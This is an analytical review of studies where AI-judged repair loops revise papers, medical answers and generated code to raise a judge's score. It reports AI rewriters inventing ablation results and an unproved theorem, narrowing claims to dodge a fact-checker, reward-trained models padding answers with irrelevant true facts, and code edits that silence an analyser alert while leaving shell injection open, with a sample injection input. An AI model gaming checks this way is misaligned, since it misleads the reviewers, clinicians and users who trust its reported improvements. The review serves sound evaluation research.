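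The rewriter changed both the wording and the content of the papers. Baumann and colleagues define laundering as cosmetic, and word counts partly support them. Hedging words such as "may" increased by 78% and emphatic words such as "robust" by 45%. But their instructions also told the model to address every weakness and to add missing comparisons and methodological details, although it had no means of running a comparison. They inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained an ablation section with invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof.

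So the 0.45 points reflect both polish and fabrication, in unknown proportions. The invented ablation is an introduced defect. It may well have addressed a problem that the review flagged, but it made the paper worse.

One objection is that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can help with readability and grammar, but reply that laundering adds no experiments and optimises for what the AI reviewer scores highly. Their argument is about the aim of the process and doesn't establish how much of the gain a human reviewer would have endorsed. A blind human rating of both versions would have been better evidence of that than a word count.

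### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hatzel and colleagues say that, unlike Baumann and colleagues, they saw no effect from instructions with little guidance. Their default instruction, which according to the main text closely follows the one Baumann and colleagues used, had an effect of only d = 0.07.

The disagreement may be partly due to a mislabelled prompt. In the appendix, the prompt that resembles Baumann and colleagues' is named "constrained". It opens with nearly the same sentences, including the "PRIMARY GOAL" of a higher score, and then adds prohibitions such as "No lies allowed". The prompt named "default" asks for minor edits that "game" the review. If the appendix has the labels right, the prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' produced the clear effect, and the two studies mostly agree. The disagreement stands if the main text is right instead, and the published code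 should show which is correct.

Under either reading, the studies differ in ways that could easily produce different results. Hatzel and colleagues removed the request for missing content, which was probably the strongest part of the original instruction. In their milder settings, the editor also addressed one criticism per round, using one type of edit from a fixed list, whereas Baumann and colleagues let the model rewrite everything at once. GPT-5.4 also probably writes better than a 35-billion-parameter open model.

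The scales also differ. A rise of 0.45 points is 5% of the range from 1 to 10. On the ACL scale, which runs from 1 to 5, 5% of the range is 0.2 points, less than half the scale's smallest step. An effect of the size that Baumann and colleagues found would leave many individual ACL scores unchanged, and noise in the reviewer's scores would hide much of the remaining effect.

### Revising only the papers that scored badly

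Noise in the reviewer's scores cancels out across a random sample of papers, but not when those scores decide which papers get revised. Most people running such a loop would let the scores decide, since nobody sends a paper back for repair after it has passed.

Suppose 100 papers all deserve exactly 6 points, the pass mark, and the reviewer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 50 papers will score below 6, with an average of 5.76. If the same reviewer scores those 50 again without any edits, their average will rise by 0.24 to 6.0, and about half will pass. This is *regression to the mean*. A group selected for low scores contains many papers that were unlucky, and their luck will be average the next time. If the papers that fail are rescored each round, only one or two of the 50 will still be failing after five rounds. An operator who also edited the papers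 in each round would probably credit the edits for the improvement.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 papers that a DeepSeek model wrote on the same topics. Another DeepSeek model, R1, reviewed them all. Papers that averaged at least 6 points were accepted, and the others were revised and reviewed again, up to five times.

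After the first revision, the average score of the 22 machine-written papers in this group rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of the 35 human-written ones from 5.66 to 6.02. Li and colleagues call this a "Revision Boost", but some of it must be regression to the mean. On average, regression can bring a selected group back to the mean of the population it came from, but no further. All the machine-written papers together averaged 6.21, which is higher than the revised group's 6.09, so regression could account for that group's entire rise. The human-written papers averaged 5.94 overall, and the revised group ended about 0.08 above that. At least that much of its rise must come from something else, though with 35 papers it could be chance.

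One candidate is style. In a separate test, a language model rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average went from 5.69 to 5.94. (Those papers also started below the overall human average, so this figure may contain some regression of its own.)

Li and colleagues had three other models score the same machine-written papers before and after the first revision, which gives a useful check.

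| Reviewer | Original | First revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, which selected the papers | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

None of the other three models scored the originals below the threshold, and the scores they gave rose by about 0.10 on average, a third of the rise in R1's scores. Regression to the mean could explain the difference, because the papers were in the group due to chance errors that lowered R1's scores, and the other models did not make those errors. The revisions may also have suited R1's scoring in particular, since they followed R1's reviews. Having R1 rescore the unedited papers would separate the two explanations.

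Human reviewers, not Qwen, had decided which papers were rejected in Hatzel and colleagues' experiment, so Qwen's errors played no part in the selection. When Qwen scored the rejected papers again without edits, 26% of the scores rose and 29% fell, with no sign of regression toward the mean.

A few human-written papers, 5% of the total, were still below the threshold after five revisions. R1 scored them 5.49 at the start and 5.61 at the end, and the other three models scored the last version slightly lower than the first. Because these papers were selected for repeatedly failing, their flat scores are weak evidence about revision in general. But their real ICLR reviewers had given them middling scores, and ICLR accepted one of them in 2024. Li and colleagues found that R1 tended to give lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts used more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation".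 An author revising such a paper to pass R1's review might find it easiest to make the paper's criticism sound more positive.

### Following individual criticisms

Scores are a poor substitute for a count of defects. Li and colleagues came closer to one by tracking the criticisms of the 22 machine-written papers from the first review to the second. GPT-5 judged that the second review repeated 133 of them and did not repeat the other 117. Two of the researchers compared the relevant paragraphs in both versions for each of those 117, and agreed in 81 cases that the revision was an improvement.

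The other 36 flags, or 31% of those that disappeared, had no improvement that both judges agreed on. Not all of these are defects that remained after the flag disappeared, since some of the criticisms may have been wrong and a reviewer this variable may have failed to repeat a valid one. But 36 could also be an undercount, because a defect can be improved without being removed, and the judges knew which version was the revision, which may have biased them in its favor.

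Li and colleagues report 81 improvements among 174 issues, or 47%, after excluding 56 that no textual edit could resolve, such as requests for new baselines. Their counts don't quite add up, because 133 plus 117 minus 56 is 194, which would make the rate 42%. They conclude that revision guided by an AI reviewer can improve weak papers, and at either rate this evidence supports that conclusion better than the scores do.

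In the same experiment, the model that wrote the papers predicted its experimental results instead of running any experiments, to save computing time. R1 nevertheless accepted 78% of these papers in the first round, against 49% of the human-written ones. It could hardly have detected the problem from the manuscripts, and human readers might have missed it too. Still, when human annotators compared 15 pairs in which R1 had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper, they preferred the human-written one in 57% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33%.

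### When the repairer can run experiments

One way to keep an automated editor from inventing results is to bar it from changing them. Zhao and colleagues did this in APRES, a 2026 system that revises manuscripts against a rubric trained to predict citations. According to *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), APRES may change only a paper's presentation, not its experimental results.

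AppliedScientist, by contrast, lets the repairer do the missing work. Starting from a paper and its code, it can reproduce results, add baselines and run new experiments in each round before updating the manuscript. A round takes about nine hours on one large graphics processor. An AI reviewer then reviews the new version with no memory of earlier drafts or scores. This removes the revision history that may have inflated the judge's scores in the college essay experiment. Vats and colleagues ran the system for five rounds on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and 5 narrowly accepted.

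The results from Vats and colleagues are the best evidence in the peer-review literature that a rising score reflects a better paper. When a reviewer asks for a missing baseline, running it fills a real gap. Vats and colleagues count 128 of 150 weaknesses in the papers' execution as resolved, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, such as a lack of novelty or significance.

The contrast is expected, but the rules of the experiment exaggerate it. The system had to keep each paper's central contribution fixed and record a weakness as unresolved if fixing it would mean changing that contribution. Most complaints about novelty are of this kind, so the result of 2 out of 18 partly reflects what the system was allowed to try. The rule is still sensible, because writing a different paper would not repair the original, and merely describing the old idea as new would remove the complaint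 without fixing the weakness.

Vats and colleagues also included a control that the purely textual studies lack. In one condition, the system had all the same tools but received a fixed instruction to review itself in place of fresh reviews. Its scores improved much less. Noise can't explain that difference, because the same reviewer scored both conditions. Nor is regression to the mean a likely cause of the rise, since human decisions selected the papers and the AI reviewer's own score of the unrevised manuscript serves as the starting point. (One of their charts instead begins with the human reviewers' scores and continues with the AI's, so the first step in that chart mixes a change in the paper with a change of judge.)

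However, the control has a weakness. The guided system, unlike the unguided one, received criticisms from the same reviewer that later scored it. It would therefore show the same advantage even if it had learned only to satisfy that reviewer.

### What agreement from a second AI reviewer is worth

Vats and colleagues address this with an outside judge, Stanford Reviewer, whose reviews the system never saw. It also gave later versions higher scores. They ran it only on the condition that began with the papers' original human reviews, so its scores can't confirm that guided revision beats unguided revision, though they can help show whether the papers improved at all.

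How much it helps depends on what the two AI reviewers have in common. A simple way to think about it is to split any rise in a score into parts:

change in score = change in quality + change in appeal to AI reviewers generally + change in appeal to this reviewer + noise

Scoring the papers with a second AI reviewer from outside the loop removes the third part, and averaging over many papers removes most of the noise. The second part remains because both reviewers share it. Two reviewers from different developers can both give higher scores to confident abstracts and long lists of contributions.

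Some figures from Baumann and colleagues indicate how large the shared part might be. In their sample of 60 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49. GPT-5.1's correlation with human reviewers was 0.26, Claude's was 0.12, and the human reviewers' correlation with one another was 0.14. If the two models had nothing in common except whatever human reviewers agree on, the expected correlation between them would be

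0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

The actual figure is more than twice that. So perhaps half of what these two AI reviewers agree about is something that human reviewers don't jointly respond to. This estimate is very rough, because it is based on only 60 papers and the correlations are weak. The extra agreement may not reflect poor judgment, since the models might notice real faults that busy humans miss. Either way, a second AI reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence than a second independent judge's would be.

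AI reviews of the same paper also resemble each other more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues compared the wording and meaning of pairs of reviews, using only the sections on weaknesses and questions, and found an average similarity of 0.84 for AI reviews and 0.66 for human reviews. If two checkers tend to raise the same points, a revision that clears one checker's findings will often clear the other's, whether or not it removed the defects.

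The reviewers in AppliedScientist may well be better than these. On 650 ICLR papers, the system's own reviewer had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the average human rating, and Stanford Reviewer had 0.51. An average of several human ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so a higher correlation is easier to reach. But the 650 papers were ordinary submissions, not papers revised over five rounds to satisfy an AI reviewer.

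Both reviewers also judge the manuscript without seeing its code or experimental records. An invented ablation can look the same on the page as a properly run one, and somebody would have to rerun the experiments to tell them apart. One of the laundered papers that Baumann and colleagues inspected gained a whole section of made-up accuracy figures while its score rose by at least a point.

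## Medical answers corrected by an automated fact-checker

A clinical guideline states specific thresholds and names specific drugs, so a checker can compare a sentence directly with the guideline, whereas judges of essays and research papers mostly give opinions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a repair loop around such a checker, then audited by hand every claim it rejected on its first pass.

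The loop answered 160 questions about heart disease. Of these, 100 described patients from published case reports, and the other 60 were factual. The reference text consisted of four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines dated from 2021 to 2025.

### One claim through the loop

One claim in the answers concerned atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of fast beating in the heart's upper chambers that an implanted device records. The answer put the threshold at 175 beats per minute, but the guideline puts it at 170. A claim like this goes through five stages:

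1. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, without seeing the guidelines. The figure of 175 enters here.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into single claims. It sets aside statements about the individual patient, which no guideline can confirm.
3. A search retrieves the five guideline passages that most resemble the claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with those passages and returns "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", with a one-sentence reason.
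5. If any claim is refuted, GPT-5.4 receives it with the reason and rewrites the answer, under instructions to keep everything else. The new answer goes back to stage 2. The loop allows up to three rewrites.

The checker accepted the incorrect figure of 175 in two different answers. Ideally, the search would have found the passage with 170, the checker would have refuted the claim, and the rewrite would have changed the number. The error was found only because a doctor later reviewed a sample of the accepted claims.

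Masimov and colleagues tried four versions of the search and ran each three times on every question, producing 1,920 final answers. The counts below can therefore include the same false claim several times.

### What the checker refuted

The checker refuted 606 claims on the first pass. The audit sorted them into four classes.

| Finding of the audit | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True error: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
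| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Deviation from another source: an outside source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the checker's flags were true errors, so counting every flag as an error would have overstated the number of errors it found by more than a factor of two.

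The precision depends on some debatable labels. A doctor who wants current guidance would probably count an outdated threshold as an error, which would raise precision from 47% to 53%. The 235 checker errors are also less certain than the 284 true errors. An internist confirmed the true errors, but the paper describes no such confirmation for the checker errors. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, agreed with the checker on 113 of them. If all 113 were real errors, precision would be about 66%, but both models might have misread the same passages.

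The checker was fairly good even though about half of its refutations were wrong, because most of the claims it judged were true. It accepted 14,274 claims, and a blind review suggests that about 97% of those were correct. It therefore wrongly refuted only about 2% of the correct claims, but there were so many correct claims that these wrong refutations were about as numerous as the true errors it caught.

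Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar imbalance in VeriScore, a fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. This sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain the imbalance. VeriScore also gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support. A repair loop acts only on rejections, which were the checker's less reliable verdicts in both studies.

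### What correction did to the claims

Depending on the search, 85% to 95% of the correction loops converged, meaning that the checker refuted nothing in the final version. To find out what happened to the refuted claims, Masimov and colleagues grouped the 606 refutations into 160 distinct claims (the match with the number of questions is a coincidence) and followed each one to the end.

| Outcome | True error | Checker error | Other source | Other version |
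|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Narrowed | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by the rewrite | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still refuted at the limit | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The rewriter corrected 38 of the 59 true errors, but it also turned 15 correct claims into errors because the checker had wrongly refuted them. This overcompliance also occurs when models revise code. The rewriter left only 12 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims alone, which is unsurprising because its instructions were to fix the stated problem.

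After the last rewrite, the checker still refuted 76 claims across the 1,920 answers. Of these, 49 were real errors, including 17 that the correction had introduced. The other 27, which Masimov and colleagues call phantom refutations, had been correct before the checker refuted them and the loop rewrote them.

The figure of 17 is probably too low, because it includes only introduced errors that the checker later refuted. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44 instances of correction harm. Some of the remaining 27 may come from variation between runs, but others are probably new errors that the checker accepted.

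A second loop has a similar tradeoff. In *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a program checks each claim in an answer against web evidence and passes the false and unverified ones to a model for rewriting. Human reviewers examined 30 corrected answers, whose originals averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims. The loop corrected 67% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones, or about 1.6 errors corrected and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. A lost claim may only be missing from the new answer, which is milder than turning it into an error.

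Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 claims that they took to be true, each with evidence for and against it, so the right response was to change nothing. According to a language-model judge, the result kept the original meaning in 87% of cases when one model was both checker and rewriter, but in only 60% when another model filled both roles. The test is deliberately hard, since real searches don't always return contradictory evidence, but it isolates the damage a loop can do when there is nothing to repair.

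### Narrowing

In 36 of the 160 cases, the revised answer kept the claim in a weaker form that the checker no longer refuted. Masimov and colleagues call this *narrowing*. Whether it is a good repair depends on what the guideline supports and what the reader asked.

Weakening a claim is sometimes the right correction. In ESC guidelines, "is recommended" marks the strongest class of advice and "should be considered" a weaker one. If an answer recommends a treatment that only "should be considered", softening the wording makes it accurate. A weaker claim is also correct when an answer extends advice about one group of patients to everyone. Of the 59 true errors, 14 concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation and 6 the population.

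For a wrong number, weakening is usually a poor substitute for looking up the right one. The claim about a threshold of 175 beats per minute could change in several ways (these rewrites are invented):

- "The threshold is 170." This removes the error.
- "Episodes at 175 or above count." This is true, since 175 is above 170, but a reader learns nothing about an episode at 172.
- "The threshold is a rapid atrial rate." This is also true, but useless to anyone who asked for the number.
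- "The threshold is usually around 175." This still misleads the reader, but the checker may find it too vague to refute.

The last rewrite keeps the error but stops the checker from flagging it. The second and third remove the false statement, but also the information that the question asked for. If the original number had been right, these two rewrites would have removed correct information for no benefit.

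Discarded content seems to have been the larger problem in this study. Only 8 of the 36 narrowed claims were true errors to begin with. Another 17 were correct and supported by the guideline. The remaining 11 had support elsewhere but not in the guidelines, so they are harder to judge. A system meant to answer from the guidelines alone arguably should trim such claims, but a doctor who just wants a good answer loses information when it does.

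Masimov and colleagues forbade hedging in the first draft because hedged language "can smuggle errors past verification". A sentence such as "rates of around 175 may be relevant" gives the checker almost nothing to contradict. Forcing the model to commit itself makes its errors easier to catch, but probably also makes it state things with more confidence than it should. The published prompts suggest that the same rule applied to the rewrites. If so, it did not prevent narrowing, since a rewriter can drop a number or restrict a claim to fewer patients without hedging.

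### Two ways to count the remaining errors

The loop still did a lot of good, reducing the number of genuine errors that the checker flagged from 284 to 49, or by 83%. Those 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%). GPT-5.4 had written the drafts from memory, which is a hard starting point, and each answer cost less than two cents to produce and check. A better checker might do less damage. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims as GPT-4.1-mini, it would have left alone 45% of the instances that ended in correction harm.

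Masimov and colleagues describe the result as a reduction by roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers. Counting claims both times, the drop is from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold.

A bigger limitation is that the 1.7% leaves out every error that the checker accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. They came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had already judged a second time. The internist read all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, and found 3 wrong, and 89 of the 289 that it did not dispute, and found 2 wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

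(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, 3.2% is about 452 errors, or roughly one for every four answers. All five errors that the internist found were near misses, such as 175 for 170 or a recommendation one class too strong, and none was an invention. Some near misses matter little to a patient, but a wrong threshold can also change a treatment decision.

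With these undetected errors included, there were about 284 + 452 = 736 errors at the start and 49 + 452 = 501 at the end, a reduction of about a third. At the ends of the confidence interval, the reduction would be 62% or 19%. The estimate rests on five errors and one doctor's judgement. It also assumes that false claims the checker accepted survived the rewrites, which is likely because the rewriter was told to keep everything else. The true reduction could be smaller, because the estimate leaves out any errors that narrowing or correction hid from the checker.

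The checker also seems to have missed many errors. A single run flagged between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct true errors. Combining the flags from three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, depending on the search. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the pipeline three times where recall matters.

That advice needs some care, because each run appears to have started from a newly written answer. If one run's draft never mentioned the false threshold, the checker had nothing to catch, but that run still counts as a miss. Some of the variation between runs may come from the writer. A flag on the second draft only helps someone reading the first draft if both contain the same error. Checking one fixed answer three times would show how much the checker's own inconsistency contributes. However, the checker's recall over all errors could be lower than these figures, because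 the 59 errors include only those it flagged in at least one run.

### Raising a factuality score without correcting anything

Some fact-checkers rate a whole text instead of judging single claims, and a few of the older ones were easy to fool. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended phrases with no content to summaries and scored them again. In one example, a false statement about water having a "structural memory" scored 0.005 out of 1. Adding the fragment "The document discusses" to the end raised the score to 0.49. On average, such phrases raised the scores given by several specialised checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as real corrections did.

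These phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, but it tended to rely on its prior knowledge. When the source text contradicted common knowledge, it sometimes gave a higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the source. It did this in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A guideline checker with the same weakness could pass an outdated threshold because the model was trained on the old edition.

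Checkers that split a text into claims should be harder to fool with an empty phrase, because it contains no claim to verify. They have a newer problem, which is that they reward true statements regardless of whether anyone asked for them. Their usual score is *factual precision*,

P = S / T

where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer can raise P by correcting false claims, but also by deleting them, by deleting everything except the safest claims, or by adding easy facts.

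Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) encountered the last of these while training a model with VeriScore's verdicts as the reward. Asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly all the claims in the answer were true, but hardly any were about Wildes.

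In their later tests, rewarding precision alone raised it from 45% to 70%, but a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported facts raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues instead added a reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original's, precision was 68% and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54% of the time. No human rated any of these answers. Training also optimizes for a high score much more strongly than a few rewrites do, so a repair loop would probably show weaker effects.

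### Why precision needs coverage beside it

The opposite strategy is to say very little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained to avoid errors drifted towards "overly brief or uninformative answers". Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they retrained one small model with five published methods for improving factuality. The model trained with one of these methods, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model. But its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

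A measure of *coverage* exposes this immediately. One simple version is recall up to a target number of facts, K:

R = min(1, S / K)

With K set to 20, FAITH's average recall was about 2%, and the untrained model's was 47%. This version of recall still counts any supported claim, relevant or not. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the answers from every method that wrote long answers. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points, although human labels suggest that the filter also removed many relevant claims.

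Precision can vary widely depending on how answers with no checkable claim are counted. FAITH often gave such answers on a set of general questions, and its precision was 10% if they count as zero and 78% if they are left out. A repair loop that deletes every flagged claim would create the same ambiguity, so a report of its precision should also state how many claims and empty answers remain.

The same effect can reverse a comparison between models. In Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), *The FACTS Leaderboard*, GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6% of the factual questions it attempted, slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 at 48.7%. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer about two thirds of the questions, so it was right on only 16% of all questions, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. For longer answers based on a document, Cheng and colleagues use a language model to disqualify any that don't address the request.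 In one of their examples, the user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the answer is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This answer is consistent with the document, so it would pass a checker that looks only for false claims.

Coverage alone is no better as a target. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Eat Your Precision* that models trained only to cover a list of required points wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, these answers beat the original model's only 22% of the time. Training that also required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct raised that share to 74%.

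A scoring rule from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines the two in a way that suits narrowing particularly well. It starts from a list of facts that a good answer should contain. A fact earns 1 point if the answer states it correctly, a fraction of a point if the answer is right but imprecise, nothing if it is missing, and a negative amount if the answer contradicts it. Without the partial credit, the score is

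s = (M − c·C) / (M + S + c·C)

where M is the number of facts stated correctly, S here is the number missing, C is the number contradicted, and c is the penalty for a contradiction. Suppose a question about atrial high-rate episodes calls for four facts, and the penalty is 1. An answer with three of them right and a threshold of 175 scores (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If the rewriter deletes the threshold, the answer scores 0.75, and if it changes the number to 170, it scores 1. Precision would be 100% after either rewrite.

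## Generated code revised until a security analyser reports nothing

Essays and medical answers need a human judge. For some kinds of code, researchers can instead run the program, attack it, and compare the results with a security checker's findings.

### One rule and the line it flags

A static analyser compares source code with a list of rules. Its flags usually go by the name of alerts or warnings. Bandit, an analyser for Python, parses a program into a tree of its grammatical parts and inspects each part. Semgrep searches for patterns that look much like the code itself. One of its rules, subprocess-shell-true, flags lines like this one, from an invented web page that tests whether another computer is reachable:

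```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
```

The line joins the address a visitor typed to the command `ping` and passes the result to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells accept several commands separated by semicolons, so a visitor who types `example.org; cat passwords.txt` makes the server run a second command that reads out a file. The usual repair avoids the shell and passes the address as a separate item, which turns the semicolon into part of an odd address:

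```python
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])
```

The rule works because the danger is visible in the line. Suppose the same site shows an invoice to anyone who enters its number. Every line looks ordinary. The fault is that the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to that person, and noticing it requires knowing who is supposed to see which invoices. Faults of logic and authentication are often like this, and a configuration fault may be in the server's settings, outside the code. More advanced analysers trace data from one function to another, but this doesn't reveal what the program is meant to do.

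For the same reason, analysers raise false alarms. A line with `shell=True` and a fixed command is harmless if no visitor can influence the command, but the rule flags it anyway.

### Feedback during generation

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of giving a model these alerts while it is still writing. Semgrep checks the code after every line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and everything after it, adds the alert to the model's context, and lets the model continue. The *Comment* method inserts the alert into the code as a comment. The *Steering* method adds it to the instructions along with a recommended fix, which the model should follow only if the fix doesn't conflict with the task.

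They compared these with two repair methods that work on finished programs. FDSP has a model propose fixes for Bandit's findings and apply them until Bandit reports nothing. The researchers also ran FDSP with Semgrep. PromSec uses a trained network to guide the rewriting towards fewer Bandit findings. The control, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser.

The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Each of the three sets of Python tasks has its own measure of security, independent of the analysers:

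- SecEvalPlus: 140 tasks with security tests.
- BaxBench: 84 web server tasks, with real attacks on the running server.
- RiskyPy: 73 tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, with a language model, GPT-5.1, judging whether each program works and is secure.

### Twelve gains, two of them confirmed

RiskyPy should be the best case for an analyser. Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP were each tested on three models, giving twelve comparisons with unguided code. In all twelve, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure according to GPT-5.1 rose significantly in only two.

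(PromSec isn't among the twelve. It broke so many programs that even the share of working programs without alerts fell.)

The results for Steering show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Working, no alerts: unguided | With Steering | Working and secure: unguided | With Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% | 39.7% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% | 44.3% | 34.7% | 30.6% |
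| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 64.4% |

The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, so the ten non-significant results are not just gains that were too small to detect. Some could still be real gains, because a comparison on only 73 tasks can miss one.

Hidden defects explain only part of the gap. GPT-5.1 judged between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs to be secure. Clearing a false alarm on one of these raises the share of programs the analysers pass but can't raise the share that are working and secure. With DeepSeek, the analysers at first passed only 10% of programs, when 52.5% were working and secure, and even after Steering they passed fewer than GPT-5.1 did. Their results still overstated the improvement, as they did with the two Qwen models, where the analysers also ended up passing more programs than GPT-5.1 did.

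Some of GPT-5.1's verdicts may be wrong. When two software engineers labelled the same 50 programs, they agreed on only 33, and GPT-5.1 matched them on 28 of those. Errors at that rate could shrink a real gain, but not from 47 points to the 12 measured for DeepSeek. If GPT-5.1 mislabelled 15% of working programs in each direction, a true gain of 47 points would still show up as about 30.

That gain of 12 points, from 52.5% to 64.4%, is the best result for Steering. FDSP with Bandit did slightly better at 66.2%, the other significant gain. But Self-Refine reached 63.5% with no analyser at all, so much of the improvement may come from having the model reconsider its code. Steering's clearest advantage is cost. It used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. (It didn't save time, because running the analyser after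 every line made it slower than FDSP.)

Even here, Steering broke some programs. The share of DeepSeek's programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%, while the share that GPT-5.1 judged secure, whether or not they worked, rose from 54.3% to 77.6%.

### Five outcomes for an alert

Lunghi and colleagues also followed what happened after each alert under Steering. They paired each program with every rule that had interrupted it, compared it with the unguided program for the same task, and assigned the first outcome in this list that applied:

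| Outcome | Meaning | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | The rule still flags the code, or the unguided program was already secure | 60 | 204 | 220 |
| Broke | The unguided program worked and the new one doesn't | 24 | 51 | 32 |
| Already broken | The unguided program didn't work either | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Silenced | The alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure | 9 | 20 | 28 |
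| Solved | The alert is gone, and the program works and is secure | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Total | | 106 | 320 | 354 |

The counts cover all three sets of tasks. The smaller Qwen model ran once and the others three times, so only proportions can be compared between columns.

Silenced and Solved together cover the insecure programs that lost their alert and kept working. Of these programs, 9 of 10 were still insecure for the smaller Qwen model, 20 of 35 for the larger one, and 28 of 92 for DeepSeek.

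The label "Did nothing" is misleading because it includes programs that were secure until Steering broke them. On BaxBench and RiskyPy, Steering left DeepSeek with 76 fewer working programs over three runs, but only 32 of its alerts have the label "Broke". The order in which the labels apply probably explains most of the difference.

Whether an alert ended up as Solved depended a lot on the kind of fix it needed. One rule requires a simple substitution, replacing Python's standard reader for XML, a data format, with a hardened version. DeepSeek solved 30 of these 99 alerts and broke 2 programs. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs any text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such alerts without breaking any programs, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs. The models differ in age, size and developer,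 so it's hard to say which of these matters.

### One silenced alert in code

Lunghi and colleagues don't print the code of a silenced alert, so this example is invented. A repairer receives the alert about the `ping` line and writes:

```python
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host])
```

This looks a lot like the correct repair. The command is now a list and `shell=True` has gone, so the rule no longer matches. But `sh` is the shell, and it receives the same joined text as before, so a visitor can still add a second command after a semicolon. (Another rule might catch this version. Whether the edit hides the defect depends on the analyser's whole list.)

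A tester can tell the two repairs apart by entering `example.org; touch test.txt`, which would make a shell create a file, and checking the server for that file. The file appears after the second repair but not after the correct one.

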